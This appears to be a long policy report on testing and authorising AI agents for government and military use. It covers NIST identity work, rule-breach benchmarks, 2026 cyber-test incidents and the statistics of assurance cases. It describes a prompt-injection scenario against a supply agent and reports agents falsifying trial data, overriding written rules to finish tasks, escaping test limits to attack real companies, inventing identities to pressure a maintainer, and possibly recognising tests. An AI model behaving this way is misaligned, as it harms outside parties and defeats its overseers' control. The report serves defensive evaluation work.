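Federal security officers generally follow NIST's standards, but its work on agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk, says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as a planned project. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with *Back to the Future*.

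In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). NIST wrote them for online services in general, but a stolen token is just as dangerous when it belongs to an agent.

NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects. The outline NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI and assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for moderate-impact systems. NIST has since renamed the project "Control Overlays for Super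 Intelligence Systems".

Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Until one exists, an agency that receives a request from another agency's agent needs a separate arrangement for verifying the request, or a person to confirm it.

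None of this is a reason to postpone the basic defences. NIST argues in *Back to the Future* that existing identity and access standards are the right starting point, and an organisation that still shares passwords gains little by waiting for an agent standard.

### The supply agent's access rights

The headquarters runs the supply agent on its secret network and has a separate agent read messages from outside. The supply agent can never see more than the officer who gave it the task can. Its rights are as follows.

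| Resource | Supply agent's right | Credential expires | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and readiness reports | Read, for units in the current operation | At the end of the run | It reads a local copy and states the copy's age |
| Messages from allies and hauliers | None; the reading agent passes on places, dates and quantities | Not applicable | Officers read new messages themselves |
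| Requests for information | Send to a cleared recipient after an officer approves | After one message | An officer asks by radio |
| Queue of proposals for the staff | Add, but not edit or delete | At the end of the run | It saves proposals locally for 72 hours, then stops |
| Movement orders and targeting systems | None | Not applicable | None |
| Policy rules and its own permissions | None | Not applicable | None |
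| Logs | None; the harness writes them | Not applicable | The harness stores them locally |
| Other networks | None; a trained officer transfers cleared text | Not applicable | None |

Suppose an enemy takes over a civilian haulier's email account and sends a delivery notice with a hidden instruction to reply with every brigade's fuel position. The reading agent may follow the instruction, but it has no stock figures and can't send email. The instruction doesn't fit into a field for places, dates or quantities, so it never reaches the supply agent. If it did, an officer would still have to approve any message the supply agent tried to send.

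An enemy who understands this arrangement would send a false message in the right format, such as a notice that 40,000 litres of fuel will arrive on Thursday. Every identity, permission and credential would be in order, and the supply agent might propose moving fuel away from a brigade that is about to run out. The headquarters therefore requires a second source, such as a call to the depot, before any proposal may rely on a delivery reported only by an outside message.

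## Measuring how often agents break the rules

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Researchers measure how often by giving agents tasks with rules attached and counting the breaches. In recent tests, the share of runs with an observed breach ranged from zero to almost nine in ten, depending on the model, where the rule appeared and how much pressure the instructions put on the agent to finish.

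### Following a written service policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer service work. Each agent had a written policy and tools for reading and changing records, and it dealt with a customer played by another model. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks, such as returns and changes of address, and 50 airline tasks. A program scored each conversation by comparing the final database with the state it should have reached. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks.

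Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent gets a task right in six of eight attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four of those attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%, although the ordinary success rate is 75%. The final figure is the average over all tasks.

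An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably on all of them. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half has an average of 50%, and so is its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts. An agent that completes every task half the time has the same average, but its pass^8 is about 0.4%. A ministry could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it could not rely on the second for casework. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was below 25%.

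That model is now old, but researchers still use the method. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telecoms tasks in which the customer can also operate the system, as people do when they call technical support. *CAST* (2026) describes another, τ-trait, which varies the customers' personalities and adds telehealth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the original tasks to study consistency and rule-keeping. The tests by Hong and colleagues are a better guide to how more recent models behave under a full written policy.

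A deploying body should calculate a separate pass^k for mission-critical constraints, counting a run as a success if the agent kept all of them, whether or not it finished the task. Pass^k on completed tasks is unsuitable for this because it counts giving up and paying out money unlawfully as the same failure. Comparing final database states also can't detect that an agent read a forbidden medical record, because reading leaves the database unchanged.

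Measuring how often an agent breaks the rules requires a record of its actions. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's tool calls against a list of lawful and unlawful actions, with citations to EU law. The requests are ordinary ones that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, on subjects including data protection and discrimination. The paper also tests whether agents comply more often when their instructions include the legal text and tell them to follow it. The benefits agent needs a similar test based on the ministry's own statute instead of EU law.

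### When a performance target conflicts with a rule

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, December 2025) uses 40 scenarios to test what agents do when they can't reach a target honestly. It now includes models from 2026. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a medical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but the database holds only 30, plus 25 patients whose test result is just above the limit. An agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 results were typing errors, overwrote them all with lower numbers and recorded the change as a data quality correction.

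Each of the 12 models faced every scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with a statement of why the target mattered. Four models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a constraint, and none of them judged its own runs. Claude Opus 4.7 broke constraints in none of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Nine of the 12 models did so in at least a quarter of their runs. Because there were only 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 9% on scenarios like these.

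Agents broke the rule more often when ordered to reach the target than when told why it mattered. In 50 pairs of runs the agent broke the rule only when given the order, and in 30 pairs only when given the reason. Removing the word "must" from an agent's instructions would therefore help only a little. The agent's role mattered far more in one comparison. Agents checking experimental data manipulated it in 66.7% of runs when the check was for a journal article, but in only 4.5% when the same kind of check was for a grant renewal. A ministry therefore can't assume that an agent which behaved well on housing claims will do so on disability claims, even if it uses the same tools.

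Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found two changes in the breach rate that were clearly larger than chance would explain. Both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT and from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok. In three other families, breaches became less serious.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger test that is closer to office work. It uses seven invented organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, an employee hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can't complete it without breaking a rule that the employee has no power to lift. For example, a payment may still lack a second signature. A program checks whether the agent touched the protected item, so no judge has to interpret the agent's motives.

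Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared and whether agents were told to persist. The rule was either in the employee's instruction or only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Agents told to persist were asked at the start not to stop until the work was done, and received up to six automatic reminders if they did stop. The average breach rates over 12 open models were as follows.

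| Where the rule appeared | Without instructions to persist | With instructions to persist |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of breaches of document rules by agents instructed to persist, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these breaches, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often gave the user's goal as the reason for overriding the rule. One agent noted that an emergency option was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used it for something else.

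Half of the breaches that appeared only when agents were told to persist came before any reminder, so the initial request was enough to produce them. Such requests are common in agent prompts, and a public body can leave them out. It can also copy its mission-critical constraints from the procedure manual into the agent's instructions, an easy change that coincided with a large drop in breaches in this test.

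Models varied widely around the averages. When instructed to persist, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google's Gemini line, and only older open ones from OpenAI. Every approver in the test was also away, so the agents had nobody to ask. An agent that can refer doubtful cases to an official has an easier way to keep the rule, and a deploying body should test whether its agent does so.

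### Simulated crises and the law of armed conflict

Military researchers began with war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of invented countries and choose moves such as negotiating, arming or attacking. All five models, none of which is current, tended to escalate in patterns that were hard to predict.

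Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash over more than 300 turns. The models anticipated each other's moves and used deception, and each had a recognisable style of play. All three readily used nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that every game was in English, and examines whether the models would show more restraint in other languages. The question matters to a coalition headquarters whose staff write to the same agent in several languages.

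These games measure how models choose when they can escalate. They contain no orders that forbid escalation, so they don't measure obedience to rules of engagement. Their results are a good reason to keep a model away from decisions about force, but say little about whether the supply agent will follow its clearance rules.

Two benchmarks test legal compliance in military settings. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions based on American military sources, including the law of war and rules of engagement, and records both accuracy and refusals. *WARBENCH* (2026) covers 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for compliance with the law of armed conflict, at 92.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0% and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a local device, scored 31.0%. A ship that loses its satellite link may have to fall back on a model of about that size, so a headquarters has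 to test the fallback model as well as the main one.

In *WARBENCH*, the strongest models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. How often a model refused to answer was unrelated to how well it followed the law, and no model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although the violence there was no milder. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to test an agent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses a better method, tracking a model's choices over a sequence of actions and measuring the legal risk they create.

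Public tests also can't cover a force's current rules of engagement. The force has to write its own scenarios from its orders, and include some in which an order changes halfway through.

### Objections to artificial tests

Researchers built these conflicts in order to find breaches. No task in *Unfinished-Bench* can be completed without breaking a rule, and Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in their scenarios' software. The breach rate therefore measures how often agents break a rule once a conflict exists. If one claim in 100 puts the benefits agent in such a position and it breaks the rule in 8.5% of those cases, it mishandles about nine claims in 10,000. That is far below 8.5%, although nine families might lose income unlawfully. Li and colleagues offer their results for comparing models and versions, and rule out using them to estimate how often incidents will happen in service.

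Test results can also be criticised for depending on how the prompts are worded. A game about a nuclear crisis encourages nuclear moves, and small changes to the scenario can alter the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that changes to the scenario significantly affected models' choices in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This makes any single percentage less reliable, but it doesn't show that the models will follow the rules in use, because officials and officers will also word their requests in ways nobody has tested. The criticism applies much less to comparisons that hold the scenario fixed and change one thing, such as the position of the rule.

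A model may also recognise a test and act differently. It might behave recklessly because it treats the people in the scenario as invented, so the test would overstate how often it breaks the rules. The test would understate this if the model behaved well because it detected that someone was checking. Events in 2026 provided evidence on the first possibility, because agents in some tests could reach real people and companies.

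### The cyber-test incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July. In August the company found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed in its first search. In each exercise the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

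Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because the names matched. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

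In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

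Neither organisation had told the agents which outside systems to leave alone. AISI had not thought it necessary, since developers train these models to respect people's interests. Both organisations later replayed the runs with clearer instructions and got mixed results, so poor instructions may be only part of the explanation.

Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last item in its context, in 55% after one further turn of its own work, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

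In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested constraints in a different place, the summary that periodically replaces the full record during a long run. The AISI team edited this summary in 16 places to show that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, the model still continued in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions. But agents that work for hours depend on summaries, so the harness should restate mission-critical constraints in full after each summary, and preferably before each important action.

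In one experiment, giving the model a way out of a task worked better than giving it a reminder. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could use a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that began when its target failed, the model always used the command within four turns. It did so in only 40% of replays that began later, when it was already deliberating about whether the internet was real. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that pressure to finish causes breaches. The benefits agent should have, from the first step, a simple way to hand back a claim it can't complete.

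Asking a model about the rules is a poor way to measure how often it breaks them. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues examined often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Li and colleagues found the same gap, with models later judging between 61% and 96% of their own breaches unethical, depending on the model. A high score on written questions about the law of armed conflict therefore shows that a model can state the law, but a commander also needs evidence that the model will follow it.

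Later models did better in some cases and worse in others. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where the new model exceeded its permitted limits more often than its two predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may partly have recognised that it was being tested. A deploying body can't tell from such a result how the model will act when it doesn't suspect a test.

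The incidents happened when models had been told to attack something and testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That should reassure a welfare ministry more than a military cyber unit, whose agents may work with attack tools every day.

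Even so, the incidents undermine much of the complaint about artificial tests. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it acted against real systems. An organisation deploying an agent therefore can't dismiss a bad test result just because the model described the test as fake. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The same applies to a deployed agent's environment, so mission-critical constraints belong in a policy check as well as in the agent's instructions.

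### How a small chance grows over many actions

An agent that rarely breaks a rule on any single action can still break it in many runs, because each run contains many actions. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of breaking a mission-critical constraint, and the actions are independent. About 4.9% of 50-action runs would then contain at least one breach (1 − 0.999^50).

At that rate, the benefits agent would mishandle about 98 claims in its 2,000 weekly drafts. The chance that eight runs in a row all keep the rule (pass^8) is 67%. If the supply agent takes 1,000 actions a day, including queries, it has a 63% chance of at least one breach each day. Cutting the chance of a breach per action to 0.001% would reduce the 490 affected runs to about five.

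An agent's actions depend on one another, because each output becomes part of the next input. At an average breach rate of 0.1% per action, 10,000 runs of 50 actions contain about 500 breaches. These could affect as many as 500 runs, if no run had more than one, or as few as ten, if one breach always led to another and the agent broke the rule at every step. Independent breaches would affect close to 500 runs, so clustering usually means fewer affected runs than the simple calculation predicts, but more breaches in each.

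The calculation underestimates the number of runs with a breach if the chance per action rises during a run, as the fading reminder suggests it might. Suppose the chance is 0.1% for each of the first 25 actions and 0.5% for each of the next 25. About 14% of runs then contain a breach, or 1,400 in 10,000. A test that used only short runs would have measured 0.1% and predicted 490. Test runs therefore need to be as long as the real ones.

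Breaches can also cluster by type of case. For example, the benefits agent might handle 98% of claims perfectly but have a 5% chance of a breach at each action when a relative writes on the claimant's behalf. The average would still be 0.1% per action, and only about 185 claims in 10,000 would contain a breach, so the overall rate would look better than in the independent case. But those 185 would be among the 200 claims where a relative writes, so the ministry would be treating nearly every claimant in that group unlawfully.

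Dependence also affects whether an agent that has gone wrong will correct itself. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions and 94% within 500. If it instead continued for the same reason at each chance to stop, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, a limit in the harness on the number of actions ends the run.

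## Deciding whether test results justify deployment

To justify deploying an agent, somebody has to show good test results and explain why the agent's behaviour in the tests is a good guide to its behaviour on the job. That explanation is much harder to give for agents than for older software.

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured justification with three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable for a particular use. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence, gathered under particular conditions, supports the claims about the system in service.

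Suppose an army claims that a loaded lorry can stop within 40 metres on a wet road, and its evidence is 50 test stops. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that every lorry has the same brakes as the test vehicle and that the track was as slippery as a real road. This argument is so obvious that hardly anyone would write it down, but for an AI agent, most of the doubt is about the equivalent argument.

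Richard and colleagues took their 240 testing practices from 26 public documents and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They conclude that claims about agents and test evidence remain useful, but that the argument connecting the two has become weak. A force can complete every test its procedures require and still know little about how the agent will behave in service.

They also separate the tester's job from the decision to field a system. Testers can report that an agent probably breaks a rule in fewer than one run in 1,000. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether that rate is acceptable, while also weighing operational need, cost and time.

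### Why tests of agents support weaker conclusions

The paper identifies seven properties that make agents hard to test. An agent may:

- keep memories from one session to the next;
- change its priorities without a new instruction;
- gain tools and data sources after approval;
- devise actions that nobody listed in advance;
- choose which sources to consult;
- vary widely between runs, because each step feeds the next;
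- hand work to other agents in ordinary language.

These properties weaken eight assumptions behind established testing.

| What testers assume | Why it may fail for an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent devises new actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent picks its own sources and reads whatever it finds there |
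| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and services | New tools and agents may join after the tests |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early differences grow during a run, and memory links one run to another |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The goal stays the same | The agent may reorder its priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look just like a misreading of orders |
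| Parts that work alone also work together | Each agent receives text from other agents that no tester supplied |
| A human can follow what the system does and step in in time | The agent may be too opaque, fast or changeable |

One of the paper's scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. A force-allocation agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that protects the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester who sorts cases by type puts them in the same class and tests only one. If the tester picks the maintenance proposal, they learn nothing about the one that would leave the attack exposed.

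In another scenario, a planning agent delegates parts of its work to three agents that handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Two staffs can give this system the same problem and receive different plans without either having made a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good. The three agents may also return sound answers that assume different troop positions and timetables. The combined plan then fails even though every part passed its own test.

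Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, mainly in American, British and NATO documents, and ran no experiments of their own. Such documents record formal procedures better than testers' informal skill. The paper is therefore good evidence about what published methods can justify, but it can't show how often agents that passed tests later failed in service.

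### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Statistics show how much depends on these assumptions. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Testers find the highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

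After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the breach rate, p, is about 0.1%. An agent with a higher breach rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The result is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with ten bad runs in 10,000. At that rate, the benefits agent would mishandle an average of two of its 2,000 drafts each week. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one bad run in 10,000. A single breach in the original 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

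Testers often run each scenario many times. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 attempts at each. If the agent either always or never breaks the rule in a given scenario, the repeats add no information and the testers have only 100 independent observations. The limit is then about 3%, or 300 bad runs in 10,000. Most agents probably fall between this case and full independence, but treating related runs as independent still makes the result look more certain than it is.

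If the agent keeps its memory across all 3,000 runs, the testers have observed only one history, and an agent in another headquarters will build up different memories. Wiping the memory before each run brings the runs closer to independence, but the results then apply only to an agent that starts with an empty memory.

**New models and tools.** Once the model changes, the old test results are for an agent that the headquarters no longer uses. If testers repeat only 300 runs on the new version and all are clean, the limit is 1%, ten times as high as before. They could rely on the old results if they could show that the change doesn't affect compliance with the rule, but developers can't yet explain a model's inner workings well enough to do so. A new tool leaves a more obvious gap, because the agent had no chance to misuse it in earlier runs.

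Repeating all the tests takes a lot of staff time, mainly because people have to judge the results. At five minutes a run, checking 3,000 runs takes 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person. A program can do much of this checking when a breach shows up in a log, but not when applying the rule requires judgement.

**Unrepresentative cases.** Suppose a relative writes on the claimant's behalf in 2% of claims, but the 3,000 test claims include none of these. The breach rate in that group is then unknown, and the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%. A proportionate sample would include only 60 such claims, and even if the agent handled all 60 without a breach, the group's breach rate could still be as high as 4.9%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the ministry needs 3,000 test runs without a breach on claims of this kind alone.

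If a model recognises some of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other runs show how it acts in service. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is normally about 3/n, but if the model recognises a share r of the tests, the limit becomes roughly (3/n)/(1 − r). For 3,000 clean runs, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and there is no limit if it recognises them all. Testers rarely know r, though Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 recognised some tests. A ministry can reduce the problem by giving the agent copies of current claims while officials do the real work and nobody acts on the agent's output, because the model then has little to help it tell the test from the job.

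These limits apply to the model's own behaviour, so they matter less for actions that a policy check can block.

### Ten claims that testers may be able to support

Richard and colleagues propose replacing a broad claim such as "the agent will follow its orders" with ten narrower claims that address the first seven assumptions. The paper leaves out human supervision because evidence for it requires studies of people working with the system.

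| Claim | How testers could support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a declared role and set of conditions | Describe the conditions and sample scenarios across them, as developers of self-driving cars do | An enemy changes the conditions on purpose |
| Testers can recognise a bad run even if the final answer looks fine | Check each step and the order of actions, sometimes with a second model as judge | Checking steps is costly, and judging models are unreliable |
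| Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Write rules that a policy check can enforce, and prove some of their properties mathematically | A general order is vaguer than anything software can prove |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat runs from an identical start and compare later behaviour with them | A good average can hide severe instability in some tasks |
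| They can trace a change to its cause | Record every step, replay runs and alter one memory at a time | A record shows what the agent used, which may not be what changed its behaviour |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information | Track which conclusions and copies came from each memory | The agent may act before the correction arrives |
| Results for single agents hold for the group, or testers have measured the difference | Test and attack the complete group, and vary how its agents connect | Tests cover only the scenarios somebody thought of |
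| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Distort the messages, and require a fixed format for handing over work | Standard formats are still emerging |
| They can trace a group's failure to its origin | Plant known faults and follow them from agent to agent | A message can have the right form and the wrong content |
| They can detect new behaviour that arises only in the group | Watch for growing inconsistency in how the agents work together | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

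The claim about software checks is the closest to practical use, because it doesn't require testers to predict what the model will do. Most of the other claims depend on recent research methods that nobody has validated in military command.

A headquarters could use a judging model to pick out runs for human attention, but shouldn't approve an agent on the model's verdict. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge performed well on every type of task. In another study, researchers raised a judge's false positives by up to 90% by rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions.

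Evidence about single agents can also mislead. In one experiment the paper cites, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. An attacker who combined them got harmful output 43% of the time. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how a military system would fail, but it shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined.

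A headquarters should measure how much results normally vary between runs before deciding whether to add a second agent. The reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. Adding an agent because of such a result may bring no benefit and leave the headquarters with more to test.

### What American, British and NATO testers must do

The main American manual for testing AI in military operations, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), does not cover agents built on large language models. As issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Its requirements are still good rules for agents. Testers must keep a set of test cases that developers never see, with realistic missions, faulty inputs and conditions unlike those in the training data. They must also examine the model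 inside the complete system, together with its human operators. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development, but it is non-binding guidance.

Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing AI models across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework, which must include performance standards and testing procedures. Major systems must be assessed by 2028, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* in the AGORA database of AI laws. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards, Lawfare reports. In the meantime, agencies could use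 the standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered, if they have them.

The Pentagon's independent test office has fewer people to oversee testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that the armed services run on their weapons, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered large cuts to the office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said they would remove redundant functions that the law did not require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in the fiscal year of the cuts.

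In a critical letter to Hegseth, members of Congress wrote that the office originally had 126 posts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also wrote that it oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, and that its annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

Staff at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office told GAO that they now oversee programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults are more likely to reach troops. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Both groups could be right about familiar weapons, which the services know how to test. A second opinion is worth more for an AI agent, because the services have no settled method for testing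 agents.

Britain's JSP 936 covers agents built on language models, but the country lacks the people and equipment to test them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Interviewees called the assurance of AI in defence "nascent" and outside contractors "critical". Defence is short of technical experts and secure computers, whereas the intelligence agencies adopted AI earlier and do most of their assurance themselves.

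The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026) says that realistic live tests of advanced systems in the UK are neither practical nor affordable, partly because satellites can watch the ranges and testers can't easily reproduce a battlefield's radio interference. The ministry wants more simulation and more testing during exercises and operations. It aims to have the common systems for this in place by the early 2030s, but the funding depends on a wider investment plan, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*. The lack of suitable ranges matters less for a supply agent, because testers can examine it with realistic data on a classified network. The shortage of experts and secure computers would delay such an agent more.

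NATO's 2021 principles call for testing throughout a system's life, within well-defined uses, but they set no pass mark or number of runs. One ally's approval of a coalition agent may therefore mean little to the others. Besides the certificate, the other allies need to see the scenarios, the versions tested and the failures, which the ally that tested the agent may have to keep secret.

### Fielding early and learning in use

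In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. In Britain, the head of military testing, Andrew Caldwell, said the war in Ukraine shows that a force may have only weeks or months to bring new technology into service, according to the defence exhibition DSEI.

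Real use also provides better evidence in some respects, because the cases are representative, the agent has its actual tools and memory, and there is no test for the model to recognise. Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence can only come from service, so a force cannot have complete proof before it deploys an agent.

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law article, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the removal of outdated barriers but say the department hasn't built the capacity to replace them. It increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. NSPM-11 requires assurance but assigns no office or money to provide it. Kane and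 Chaudhry also think hasty approval defeats its own purpose, because operators stop using systems whose failures they can't predict.

Learning in use works for faults that users notice. Officers will complain within days if an agent is slow or leaves a road off a map. If it sends a secret to the wrong recipient once in 1,000 runs, most officers will never see it, and the recipient has no reason to report it. The strategy makes this worse by basing future funding mainly on a system's usage and its effect on the mission, because an agent could score well on both while breaking its clearance rule.

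Early fielding is therefore reasonable for actions whose errors are visible and reversible, as long as withheld tools or a policy check protect the mission-critical constraints. Other actions need tests first, though some of these tests can be faster. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that test safety rules account for the different risk to life when a system carries no crew. A headquarters can also let an agent work alongside its staff from the first week without using the agent's proposals. This takes little time and produces evidence from real cases before anybody depends on the agent.

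### A short assurance case for the supply agent

The headquarters asks for approval to use the supply agent only to propose reallocations for the units in one operation, and only the headquarters' own staff will receive the proposals. The model and tools stay fixed, and the agent starts each run with an empty memory. Suppose testers have completed 3,000 clean runs on different scenarios drawn from exercises and past operations.

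| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot order a movement | Its access settings, and testers' failed attempts to issue an order | It has no tool or credential for this, so the limit holds whatever the model does | Supported |
| It cannot send a message outside the headquarters without an officer's approval and a gateway check | Logs of blocked attempts, including attacks with hidden instructions | Every message has to pass through the same software | Supported, although whether officers check carefully needs separate evidence |
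| It tries to send classified information to an uncleared recipient in fewer than one run in 1,000 | The 3,000 clean runs | The scenarios match the approved use, and the model, tools and starting memory stay the same | Supported until one of these changes |
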